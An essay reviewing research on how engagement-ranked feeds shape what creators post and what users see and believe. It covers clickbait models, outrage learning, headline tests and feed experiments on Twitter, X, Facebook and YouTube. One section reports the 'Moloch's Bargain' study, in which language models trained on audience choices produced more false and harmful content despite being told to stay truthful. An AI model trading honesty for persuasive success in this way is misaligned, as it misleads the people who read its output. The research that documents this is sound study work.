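Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research on feeds tends to miss this effect because experiments usually test whether a ranked feed changes its readers' beliefs. Clementson proposes treating ranking as a selection environment, in which some messages are rewarded and the people posting learn what spreads. A feed could then have no effect on its readers' opinions over three months and still change what gets posted over several years. His piece is a commentary,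 so the argument needs evidence from elsewhere.

### From a new ranking to a new catalogue

Suppose a cook posts two videos. One explains pasta shapes and the other is called "You have been boiling pasta wrong all your life". The ranking model predicts more engagement for the second, so the platform shows it to 50,000 people and the first to 2,000. The cook sees both numbers the next morning and makes three more videos like the second. Other cooks notice the video spreading and copy its title. One cook doesn't, because she dislikes scolding her viewers. Her audience shrinks, and she stops posting.

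The catalogue now has more scolding videos and fewer about pasta shapes. When the platform retrains its model, the log contains many reactions to scolding titles and few to anything else, so the model gets better at predicting which scolding title will do best. The cooks wanted viewers and the engineers wanted accurate predictions, but nobody wanted a site full of scolding. The process continues even when the company changes nothing, because creators keep searching for titles that rank well.

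Real creators often respond to several rankings at once. In Digiday's *How political creators are juggling platforms to find the three Rs* (2026), V Spehar, who runs a news channel, advises beginners to make videos for YouTube first, then post clips on every other platform and see where they do best. Creators care about money as well as reach. YouTube shares 55% of its advertising revenue with creators, while Aaron Parnas says he had 450 million views on Instagram in one month and earned nothing from them. If many creators follow Spehar's advice, YouTube's metric will also influence what people see on Instagram.

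### Quality and tricks in the same post

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) uses game theory to model where such a process might end. Several creators each make one item and decide how much effort to put into quality and how heavily to use tricks, such as clickbait or offensive language. Both raise engagement, but quality benefits the user, while tricks harm the user and take less effort.

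The platform shows each user the highest-engagement item that user would accept. A user accepts an item only if its net benefit is zero or more, and otherwise does something else. Creators earn a fixed amount for each user they reach, and they have to put in the effort whether or not anyone sees the result.

One simple version uses these formulas:

engagement = quality + tricks

user's benefit = quality − 2 × tricks

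Suppose that tricks cost the creator nothing:

| Item | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest item | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Rival with tricks | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Honest creator's reply | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

The rival beats the honest item with less effort, and the user ends up no better off than if they had closed the app. The honest creator can win the audience back only by adding tricks too. They can add up to 2.5, since any more would make the benefit negative and the user would refuse the item. Quality therefore still decides who wins, but it no longer helps the user, because the winner's tricks cancel out the whole benefit.

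Immorlica and her colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no creator could gain by doing something else. In this example, every creator in equilibrium puts in half as much trickery as quality, so the best items also have the most tricks. The paper proves a general form of this result for when all users tolerate tricks equally. A creator who has invested a lot in an article can make its headline more sensational before readers give up on it, so a sensational headline is not a sign of a bad article.

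Immorlica and colleagues checked this against a survey in which 1,730 people answered questions about tweets in their own feeds. They used readers' 0-to-4 ratings of a tweet's angriness as a measure of tricks, and its number of likes as a measure of quality. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological feeds. Both correlations are weak, as the researchers acknowledge, since 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Likes are also a poor measure of quality here. If angry tweets attract more likes because they are angry, the data would look the same even if they were no better than other tweets.

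In the model, making tricks harder can also lower quality. For example, if tricks take no effort, a creator with 5 units of effort can put them all into quality and still add 2.5 units of tricks. If each unit of tricks takes half a unit of effort, the creator does best with 4 units of quality and 2 of tricks, which together use all 5 units of effort. Immorlica and her colleagues infer that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as X has done, because creators would waste less effort guessing how to exploit them. But the extra quality doesn't help users in this example, because their benefit is zero in both cases.

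A platform that ranks by engagement can end up with less engagement than one that ranks by quality. This can happen when creators respond to the ranking and users differ widely in how much trickery they tolerate. Each creator then aims at one group of users, can win only a small part of the audience, and so invests little in quality. With a fixed catalogue it couldn't happen, because picking the most engaging item always produces the most engagement. The proof assumes two creators, tricks that cost them nothing, and many distinct groups of users. If all users are alike, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality. No platform can rank exactly by quality, because the log doesn't record quality directly, but a company could approximate it by asking some users.

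For users, ranking by engagement can be worse than random recommendations. Suppose a post made without effort gives the user a benefit of 1. If the platform picks posts at random, creators gain nothing from quality or tricks, so they post effortless things and users get a benefit of 1 each time. If it ranks by engagement and tricks take no effort, creators add tricks until the benefit falls to 0. This result requires that effortless posts benefit users and that users are alike. In the table, effortless posts give users no benefit, so random recommendations would also give them 0. When users differ, either system can be better for them.

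Users in the model know what an item is worth to them before they open it, unlike the YouTube viewers who fell for misleading thumbnails. When people can't judge an item in advance, the limit on tricks is weaker and the benefit can fall below zero, at least until they learn to distrust the platform.

The harm in this model comes from the part of engagement that hurts users. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar game without that part, in which engagement and benefit both equal how well an item matches a user's tastes. In equilibrium, each producer concentrates on a single feature that users care about. Producers have a reason to avoid features that rivals already cover, so they tend to serve different tastes. In simulations with artificial data and with real data on films, music and rented clothes,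 producers specialized more and users were better off when the platform more strictly showed each user the best match.

The two models thus lead to different conclusions about whether users should want creators to adapt, because the answer depends on how closely engagement tracks benefit. The result of the calculation with 1,000 tests depended on the same unknown.

### Why testing misses the response

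An A/B test compares two rankings of the same catalogue. In the terms of Immorlica's model, it measures the effect of applying a new ranking to existing posts, before creators have responded to it.

Creators have little reason to respond while a company is still testing a new ranking formula. Suppose the company tests the formula on 1% of its users, and a sensational title would bring a creator 20% more views from those users. The creator's total views would rise by only 0.2%, too little to notice. Once the company launches the formula for everyone, the same title brings 20% more views in total, and every creator has a reason to find out that it works. The few creators who adapt during the test reach both the test and control groups, so their effect cancels out when the company compares the two.

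A longer test doesn't solve this. Google found ads blindness by comparing users with different histories, but when all users share one catalogue, there is no second catalogue with a different history to compare. A company could launch a new formula in one country and compare how creators change there and elsewhere. That would be slow and yield only a single comparison, and posts cross borders.

The effect of a ranking change on creators therefore tends to arrive after the launch, when the company is already testing its next idea.

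### Learning what spreads

The models are built on the assumption that creators will find whatever the ranking rewards. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) examined whether ordinary users do something similar. The study used 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger forcibly removed from a United Airlines plane. A classifier trained on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets identified expressions of moral outrage, defined as anger or disgust at a perceived wrong combined with blame or a wish to punish.

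The researchers then compared each day's outrage with the likes and shares that the user's outraged tweets had received the day before. They controlled for how much people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. When feedback for outrage doubled, users posted 2% to 3% more outraged tweets on the next day they tweeted. The effect was weaker for people who had tweeted for longer. Brady and colleagues suggest that these people had already made their larger adjustments. If so, the daily figure understates how much they had learned overall.

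These are correlations, and people who are often outraged may choose to follow others who are. The researchers therefore ran two experiments in an imitation of Twitter, with 120 participants each. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. Then, 30 times, they chose either an outraged or a neutral tweet to post, trying to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more and more often. Participants who had seen mostly outraged tweets while scrolling preferred outrage from their first choice, by nearly five to one, and learned less from the likes.

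The second experiment rewarded some participants for neutral tweets instead, and they learned to post neutral tweets. In this setting, then, people learn to post what earns likes, whether or not it expresses outrage. If a platform gave calm posts more reach, some of its users would presumably learn to be calmer. However, the instructions told participants to collect likes, so the experiments don't show how much people care about likes when nobody has asked them to. The researchers also didn't measure the role of ranking. They point out that a feed's algorithm determines how many people see a post, and so how many can like it, but people would learn something from likes in a chronological feed too.

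Professional publishers can learn much more systematically. Upworthy, founded in 2012, became one of the fastest-growing media companies in the world by spreading stories on social media. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site tested the most promising ones on randomly chosen readers. Upworthy was running its own outer loop on headlines, in addition to the ones platforms ran on the ranking.

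*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. Each test compared headlines for the same story, so the story's subject can't explain the differences. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average headline had a click rate of 1.39%, so one negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 views. That gain is small for one story, but it can add up for a site that tests every headline.

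The study is strong evidence about what readers reward, but less so about what Upworthy then did. The site presented itself as a source of positive news, and positive words remained slightly more common than negative ones in its headlines. Headlines also got fewer clicks later in the study period, which ran from January 2013 to April 2015. Robertson and colleagues think readers may have grown used to the style. They also note that Facebook introduced new ranking policies in response to Upworthy.

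Words associated with anger had no clear effect on clicks, and words associated with fear reduced them. This seems to conflict with research that links anger to sharing. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a share, unlike a private click, tells other people something about the person who shares. Publishers would then have different incentives on a platform that gives shares a large weight than on one that counts clicks. X gives copied links much more weight than likes, and Salem, in *A free market in speech is not a free market in attention* (2026), points out that some people share an inflammatory post to condemn it. Negative articles may attract both more clicks and more shares. According to *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024), people post links to them more often, which gives journalists a reason to write more of them.

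A change of metric can also improve what creators make, as YouTube's switch to watch time seems to have done. Some misleading videos may only have dropped in the rankings, but their makers had also lost their reason to produce more. The parties that complained to Facebook also described adapting to the ranking, but with a worse result.

### Training a language model to win an audience

A creator who drafts two posts and sticks with the style that spreads further is running a small selection process by hand. El and Zou (2025) automated this process in *Moloch's Bargain* using two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people, all played by another language model,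 each picked one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people had thought about the two versions.

The instructions told the models to stay truthful, and nothing in the training asked for deception. Afterwards, a third language model checked the texts for false or harmful content. These are the results for the second method. The gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model beat an even split against its untrained version:

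| Model and task | Gain | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also checked for populist rhetoric and for posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour. Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both models and both training methods. The best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. On the same task, Llama became more popular while its disinformation fell by 29%, although El and Zou write in the text that harmful behaviour rose in every domain for both models.

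The table also doesn't show that models consistently gained popularity as they became less honest. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly sold better. Some of the increases in misleading pitches are tiny in absolute terms, since a rise from 0.91% to 1.27% means about four more in a thousand. The experiment does establish that training on an audience's choices can make a model less truthful even when its instructions forbid this, and that the result depends on the model and the task.

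The audience was simulated, so El and Zou also asked people to compare pitches by the trained and untrained versions of Llama. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which supports using simulated customers, at least for sales. The experiment leaves out anything that might restrain a human creator, such as a reputation to lose or customers who return a product that doesn't match its description.

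### Creators who don't follow the engagement

Some politicians, who have a reputation to lose, seem to resist the incentive to post what gets engagement. Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, studied more than 3.4 million tweets by candidates for the US Congress in 2020 and 2022. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and the January 6th attack on the Capitol got much more engagement than tweets about the economy, health care or education, which voters cared about more. Yet the candidates mostly wrote about what voters cared about. Even those who gained the most from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them.

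Ramaswamy and Bailey attribute this partly to diminishing returns, because each additional tweet on a divisive subject adds less engagement. They also think that candidates have to stay close to voters' priorities because they answer to voters, though this part of their explanation is theory. The result is a problem for any account in which creators simply chase engagement. It doesn't contradict what the European parties said, since the study measured subjects and the parties complained about tone, and a candidate can write about health care every day and get angrier each time. Most creators don't face an election, and for those who live on advertising income, engagement is much closer to being the goal itself.

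Another objection is that ranking explains less of how creators adapt than its critics think. In his newsletter *Never Met a Science*, the political scientist Kevin Munger argues that audience feedback to producers is by far the largest effect of social media. He also suspects that platforms like people to believe in the power of their algorithms, because advertisers pay for it. If he is right about feedback, removing the ranking would change less than its critics hope. Even if all Australians used their new right to opt out of recommendations, the people they follow would still see which posts got the most likes.

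Media Bias Detector's *examining media coverage of misinformation*, from the University of Pennsylvania, similarly attributes the spread of extreme content to demand. It cites research by Hosseinmardi and Watts, who found that people who watch such content mostly choose it themselves, and a later finding that only 0.4% of algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. These findings are evidence against the idea that recommenders push large numbers of unwilling people towards extremists. But they concern how recommenders handle existing videos and don't explain why people made those videos.

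Demand for bad news also predates recommender systems. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) recounts how television news has long opened with crime because it holds viewers' attention, and argues that ranking algorithms reproduce this preference and often intensify it. Measuring how much they intensify it requires a case in which the ranking changed but the audience didn't. Facebook's 2018 switch comes fairly close, since Europeans' taste for political anger presumably didn't rise sharply in the month Facebook changed its weights. The parties blamed the weights, but a count of their negative posts before and after the switch would be better evidence than their own account.

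## What experiments have measured about the effects of engagement ranking

Experiments are the surest way to separate the effects of a ranking from differences in its audience. Researchers either give different feeds to two random groups or collect two feeds for the same person, usually comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one. They can then measure what ranking shows people, whether people want it, and whether it changes them. News reports tend to conflate these three questions, but a feed could be full of angry posts that its reader dislikes and that don't change the reader's opinions.

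### What ranking shows people

Twitter ran the longest of these experiments. When it introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users worldwide on the chronological one. Unlike Bing, it didn't replace this holdout group's members every year. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared the group, which by then included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of the other users, who had the ranked feed. Several of the researchers worked for Twitter.

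They counted a user as reached once half of a tweet had been on the screen for half a second, and defined

amplification = (share of ranked group reached / share of chronological group reached) − 1

"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" tracked 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. It compared users with the ranked feed to users with a chronological one, and a gain of 100% means the ranked feed made users twice as likely to see a tweet from a given group of politicians. Ranking increased the reach of every party. In six countries it helped the largest mainstream party on the right more than its counterpart on the left. In Canada the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%, and in the UK the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. In Germany, the seventh country, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

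Individual politicians showed no such pattern. Both results can hold because one party can gain more reach than another even when their members gain equally, depending on how much the members' audiences overlap. Suppose ranking raises the reach of two politicians in a party from 100 people each to 150 each, and that they originally reached different people. If 100 people are in both new audiences, the party still reaches 200 people. If the new audiences don't overlap, its reach grows from 200 to 300.

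Huszár and colleagues also tested the popular belief that ranking favours extremists. Where far-left or far-right parties had many seats, ranking generally amplified them less than moderate parties. In the United States, ranking amplified partisan news sources more than neutral ones, but the details depended on which of two organizations' bias ratings the researchers used.

People in the holdout group read tweets by people who use the ranked feed. This probably makes the two groups more alike, so the true effects may be larger than those measured, and a larger sample would not fix the problem. Twitter had also used comparisons between the groups to improve the ranking, so the ranking being tested kept changing. The study also measures only who saw a tweet, not what the tweet was like.

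For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. The participants then rated the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The table gives the main differences between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings typically vary.

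| Participants' ratings | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | 0.47 |
| Author expresses anger (political tweets only) | 0.75 |
| Tweet is partisan | 0.24 |
| Tweet is hostile to the reader's political opponents | 0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | 0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | 0.12 |
| Reader feels better about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | 0.06 |
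| Reader wants to see tweets like it (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 would put the average ranked tweet above about 59% of chronological ones, and 0.47 would put it above about 68%. The differences are noticeable, particularly for anger, but the two feeds overlap a lot.

The researchers had preregistered several predictions, including that the ranked feed would make people happier and less angry. Twitter used A/B tests to find rankings that kept users coming back, and the researchers assumed pleasant feelings would do that. They were wrong about anger. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

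The study observed each participant at only one point in time. The participants came from a website for paid online tasks and were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also had to consider every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. The language model GPT-4 gave broadly similar ratings of the tweet writers' emotions, which makes it less likely that participants misjudged them.

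### Whether people want it

The last two rows of the table show that users liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall, but liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. For politics, then, the ranking favored tweets people reacted to over tweets they said they wanted.

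The result of the calculation with 1,000 A/B tests depended on r, the correlation between a change's effect on the metric and its effect on users' welfare. Milli and colleagues didn't measure r, and what people say they want may not be good for them. But their results suggest that r could have a different sign for political posts than for other posts, in which case an average over the whole feed would hide the negative correlation.

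The researchers then used the ratings to build a third feed. Each participant had said yes, no or indifferent to about twenty tweets, and the feed showed the ten they wanted most, with ties broken at random. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-ranked feed and made readers happier. This improvement came from mostly leaving out tweets by the reader's political opponents, including attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed, and readers felt no differently about either side than they did after that feed.

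The small pool of tweets may partly explain this. It held twenty tweets, far fewer than Twitter could choose from, and half came from an engagement ranking, so it may have included few civil tweets from opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents, the feed contained much less hostility and no extra tweets from the reader's own side. The result may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues cite work on Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

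In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with people's general values. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and asked them how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition or the protection of nature. A browser extension collected each user's ranked and chronological feeds, and they used a language model to label the values each post expressed.

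Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan* (2026) reports that users' values had a correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.150 with the values that ranking amplified. Both correlations are modest, and the negative one does not mean that the ranked feed opposed users' values. Suppose someone who cares more about nature than tradition follows accounts that devote 10% of their posts to nature and 4% to tradition. If the ranked feed contains 8% and 6%, ranking has worked against the person's values, but the feed still reflects them because it contains more nature than tradition.

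The researchers attribute X's promotion of content that conflicts with users' values to replies. They tracked what participants did on X for 24 hours. Participants mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched less well. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the posts Democrats replied to went slightly against their values on average. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the finding when it claims that people engage more with posts they disagree with. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, and the researchers write in an article republished by Stuff that people engage with plenty of posts that reflect their values.

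A rare reaction can still dominate a score. Infobae puts the weight of a reply at up to 27 times that of a like. If the other 93.2% of interactions were all likes, and the model's predictions matched these frequencies, the share of the score that came from replies would be

(6.8 × 27) / (6.8 × 27 + 93.2) ≈ 66%

With the weights X published in August 2026, which make a reply worth ten likes, it would be about 42%.

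That makes the explanation plausible, but the study was observational and nobody varied the weight. The data also fit another explanation, that the ranking simply favoured popular posts. X amplified posts about tradition, rules and security across the platform and demoted posts about caring for others and nature. Petrova adds that the posts with the most engagement on X as a whole tended to match Republican values. Favouring popular posts would therefore work against Democrats' values even if no Democrat ever wrote an angry reply, and the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats. Epstein told 404 Media that he would need more research to explain the difference between the parties, and Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that X no longer favours replies in the same way.

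### Whether it changes them

For three months around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw fewer posts with insults or slurs.

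Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* explains that the researchers had expected the chronological feed to make people less polarized. They found no detectable change in polarization, political knowledge or other important attitudes. A companion experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds for three months. This also changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their beliefs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

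In September 2024, five social scientists objected that Facebook's ranked feed had not been operating normally during an experiment that compared it with a chronological feed, as Jackson (2024) recounts in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*. Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed during the experiment, some of them to stop false claims of voter fraud. In their letter, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues show that these changes reduced misinformation in the ranked feed. The chronological feed may have appeared to contain more misinformation only because Facebook had temporarily reduced it in the ranked feed.

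The objection is serious for the finding about untrustworthy sources, but less so for the finding about attitudes. A cleaner ranked feed could hide harm that the ordinary one causes, but the emergency measures mainly concerned misinformation, and the experiment looked for many other effects. It also found no effect on Instagram. The experiment still can't show how people would have responded to Facebook's ordinary ranking in that election.

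Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, did find a change in opinions. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they paid 4,965 American users to keep either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. Random assignment within each group let the researchers study separately what happens when ranking is switched on and when it is switched off:

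| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched | Began ranked, stayed | Began ranked, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Finds the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

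Switching ranking on moved people towards more conservative positions by about 5 to 7 percentage points. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. Switching ranking off changed almost nothing, and a small sample can't explain this, since three times as many people began with the ranked feed as without it.

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes from the accounts people follow. X's ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organizations. People new to it began following conservative activists. If they had then gone back to the chronological feed, 60% more of its posts would have come from conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who never switched. Someone who leaves the ranked feed after years also keeps following those accounts, so turning it off doesn't undo its effect.

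The table also supports this because, after seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed gave nearly the same answers as people who had used it all along. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ in ways that no survey records, perhaps because they like to be in control, and may also react differently to ranking. The effect seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and Independents, though the sample is too small to be sure. Neither switch affected party loyalty, hostility towards the other party or satisfaction with life.

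### Recommendations and users' own choices on YouTube

Researchers studying YouTube have mostly asked whether its recommender leads people to extreme videos. Someone's viewing history isn't enough to tell, because a person who watches ten such videos may have been looking for them. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which users often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many of them wanted to watch those channels.

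In 2024, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots to try to separate the influence of users' choices from that of YouTube's recommender. Each bot first watched the videos that a real person had watched, so that it would get the recommendations that person would have received. One bot then continued with the person's actual choices, while others only followed recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person had, and the difference was largest for people who watched a lot of partisan content.

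However, a bot has no tastes that a recommendation could change, so the experiment shows where recommendations lead from a given history but not whether earlier recommendations helped form that history. It also took place after YouTube reduced recommendations of borderline videos in 2019, so the result may not hold for the earlier recommender that first worried people.

### Why the results differ

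The two experiments on attitudes conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both found that switching ranking off had no effect on attitudes, and neither found an effect on hostility between the parties. Gauthier and colleagues also asked different questions, including one about a recent investigation, and views on that are probably easier to change than party loyalty. Milli and colleagues found that ranked tweets made people feel worse about their political opponents, but they asked immediately after each tweet, and the feeling may not have lasted.

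The platform and the period matter too. People use X for politics more than they use most other platforms, and by 2023 Elon Musk owned it. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their results may depend on the owner's preferences, although Huszár and colleagues had found that ranking favoured the mainstream right well before Musk bought the company. Facebook's users in 2020 were hearing about a presidential campaign from many other sources, so their feeds may have mattered less.

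Seven weeks or three months is also short compared with the years people had already spent on these platforms. Participants in the Facebook experiment had long used a ranked feed, so it tested whether removing ranking reverses its effects. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, removing it would not reverse them, even if the original effects were large. Audits that use a chronological feed as the baseline have the same problem, because ranking has already influenced whom people follow.

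In experiments, quitting a platform entirely has sometimes had political effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook became less polarized. In a similar experiment in 2020, people reported slightly fewer net votes for Trump, but the result was not significant by the researchers' own threshold. People who quit Facebook lose the friends and comments there as well as the ranking, so these results don't isolate the effect of ranking.

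A more fundamental limit is that the experiments on attitudes all changed the feeds of only a small number of people. As in an A/B test, comparing the two groups misses anything that ranking does to both, such as encouraging politicians to post angrier things. Ranking could therefore have a large effect on society even if changing one person's feed has no effect. But these experiments don't show that it does, and their null results aren't evidence for the view of social media's critics.

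*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) suggests learning from climate science and epidemiology, which combine experiments with observation because neither is enough alone. Simulation is another way to study a whole platform at once. For *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg built a very simple platform where language models played users who could post, repost and follow one another. The platform had no ranking trained to maximize engagement, yet it developed three familiar problems: users mostly followed people from their own political side, a few accounts got most of the attention, and more polarized voices had more influence.

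Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, including a chronological feed. The remedies helped only modestly or made some things worse. They suspect the trouble starts when people repost what provokes them, because reposts bring an account more followers and so more reposts. This resembles Kevin Munger's view that audience feedback matters more than algorithms do.

The simulation shows that these problems can arise without engagement ranking, at least among simulated users. It doesn't show that ranking doesn't make them worse on a real platform. The language models were also trained on text that people wrote on and about social media, so they may have been imitating the behaviour that the simulation was supposed to explain.

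### What can be attributed to ranking

Ranking almost certainly makes a substantial difference to what people see. There is also good evidence that it makes political feeds angrier and more hostile, at least for Twitter in 2023. The Facebook experiment is consistent with this, since people saw fewer insults and slurs without ranking. But ranking doesn't make every kind of bad content more common. In the Facebook experiment it reduced posts from untrustworthy sources, whether or not the emergency measures helped, and on Twitter it generally favoured moderate parties over extreme ones.

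The claim that people don't want the political posts they get is somewhat less secure, because it depends mainly on one audit with 806 participants. The study of values supports it only indirectly. The evidence that ranking changes opinions is weaker still. One good experiment found such a change over seven weeks in 2023, among the quarter of X users who had avoided the ranked feed. These experiments did not find that switching ranking on or off changed lasting hostility between parties, though some experiments that re-ranked posts specifically by hostility did find a change. It is still unknown how ranking affects a society in which everyone has it.

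A ranked feed differs from a chronological one in many ways at once. It includes older posts and posts from strangers, applies various filters, and weights predicted reactions. The comparisons with a chronological feed therefore measure the effect of ranking as a whole, and none of them can show how much of the anger comes from the weights. Measuring that would require changing one weight and leaving everything else alone.

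X did something like this in the summer of 2026 when it raised the weight of replies to friends' posts. In his rebuttal of Epstein's study, Bier said that the change had reduced ragebait roughly tenfold. He gave no data, and as X's former head of product he has reasons to say the problem is solved. But if his figure is approximately right, a single weight was responsible for most of the ragebait in X's feed, which is a stronger causal claim than the study could support.

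## Ranking by what users say they value

A company that changes the weight on replies, as X did, is still inferring what people want from what they do, but it could also ask them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2018 post by Mark Zuckerberg that gives a good reason to ask. He wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

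### Two selves and one session

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains this gap with a model in which each user has two selves. The reflective self opens the app for something worthwhile and, after a while, would rather do something else. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one, even if the reflective self would rather stop.

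Let v be the average value of an item to the reflective self, and W the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the reflective self wants more with probability q, and the item hooks the impulsive self with probability p. Then, on average,

items watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

user's benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items that the reflective self wanted. The second covers the extra items that the user watches only because the impulsive self can't stop. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and if the benefit would be negative, it doesn't. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

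| Videos on offer | q | p | Videos watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Worthwhile for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Hard to stop | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Very hard to stop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly harder still | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A company that sees sessions grow from 10 videos to 19 or 20 can't tell from this whether the benefit has doubled or almost disappeared. In the last row, the user quits without warning. If the company can change only p, engagement peaks just before that point, at 20 videos, where the benefit is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds for other values of v and q, as long as the original videos were worth watching.

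The company in the model wants its users to be happy, and goes wrong only because it treats their behaviour as their preference. Kleinberg and colleagues allow that gripping content can be good for users. A party host can safely keep refilling the salad bowl, and if gripping videos are also more valuable, some increase in p makes users better off. But they assume that the reflective self is always right. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, which Ashton and Franklin call a guilty pleasure, and it isn't obvious that the wish should always take priority over the enjoyment.

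### Asking a few people and predicting the rest

No company can ask every user about every video, so companies ask about a small sample and train a model to predict the other answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes this process for Facebook's short videos. Every day, Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks users to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It weights the answers to correct for who was asked and who replied, and trains a small model to predict whether an answer will be favourable. The inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of the user's reactions, so the small model can learn which patterns of behaviour go with a favourable answer.

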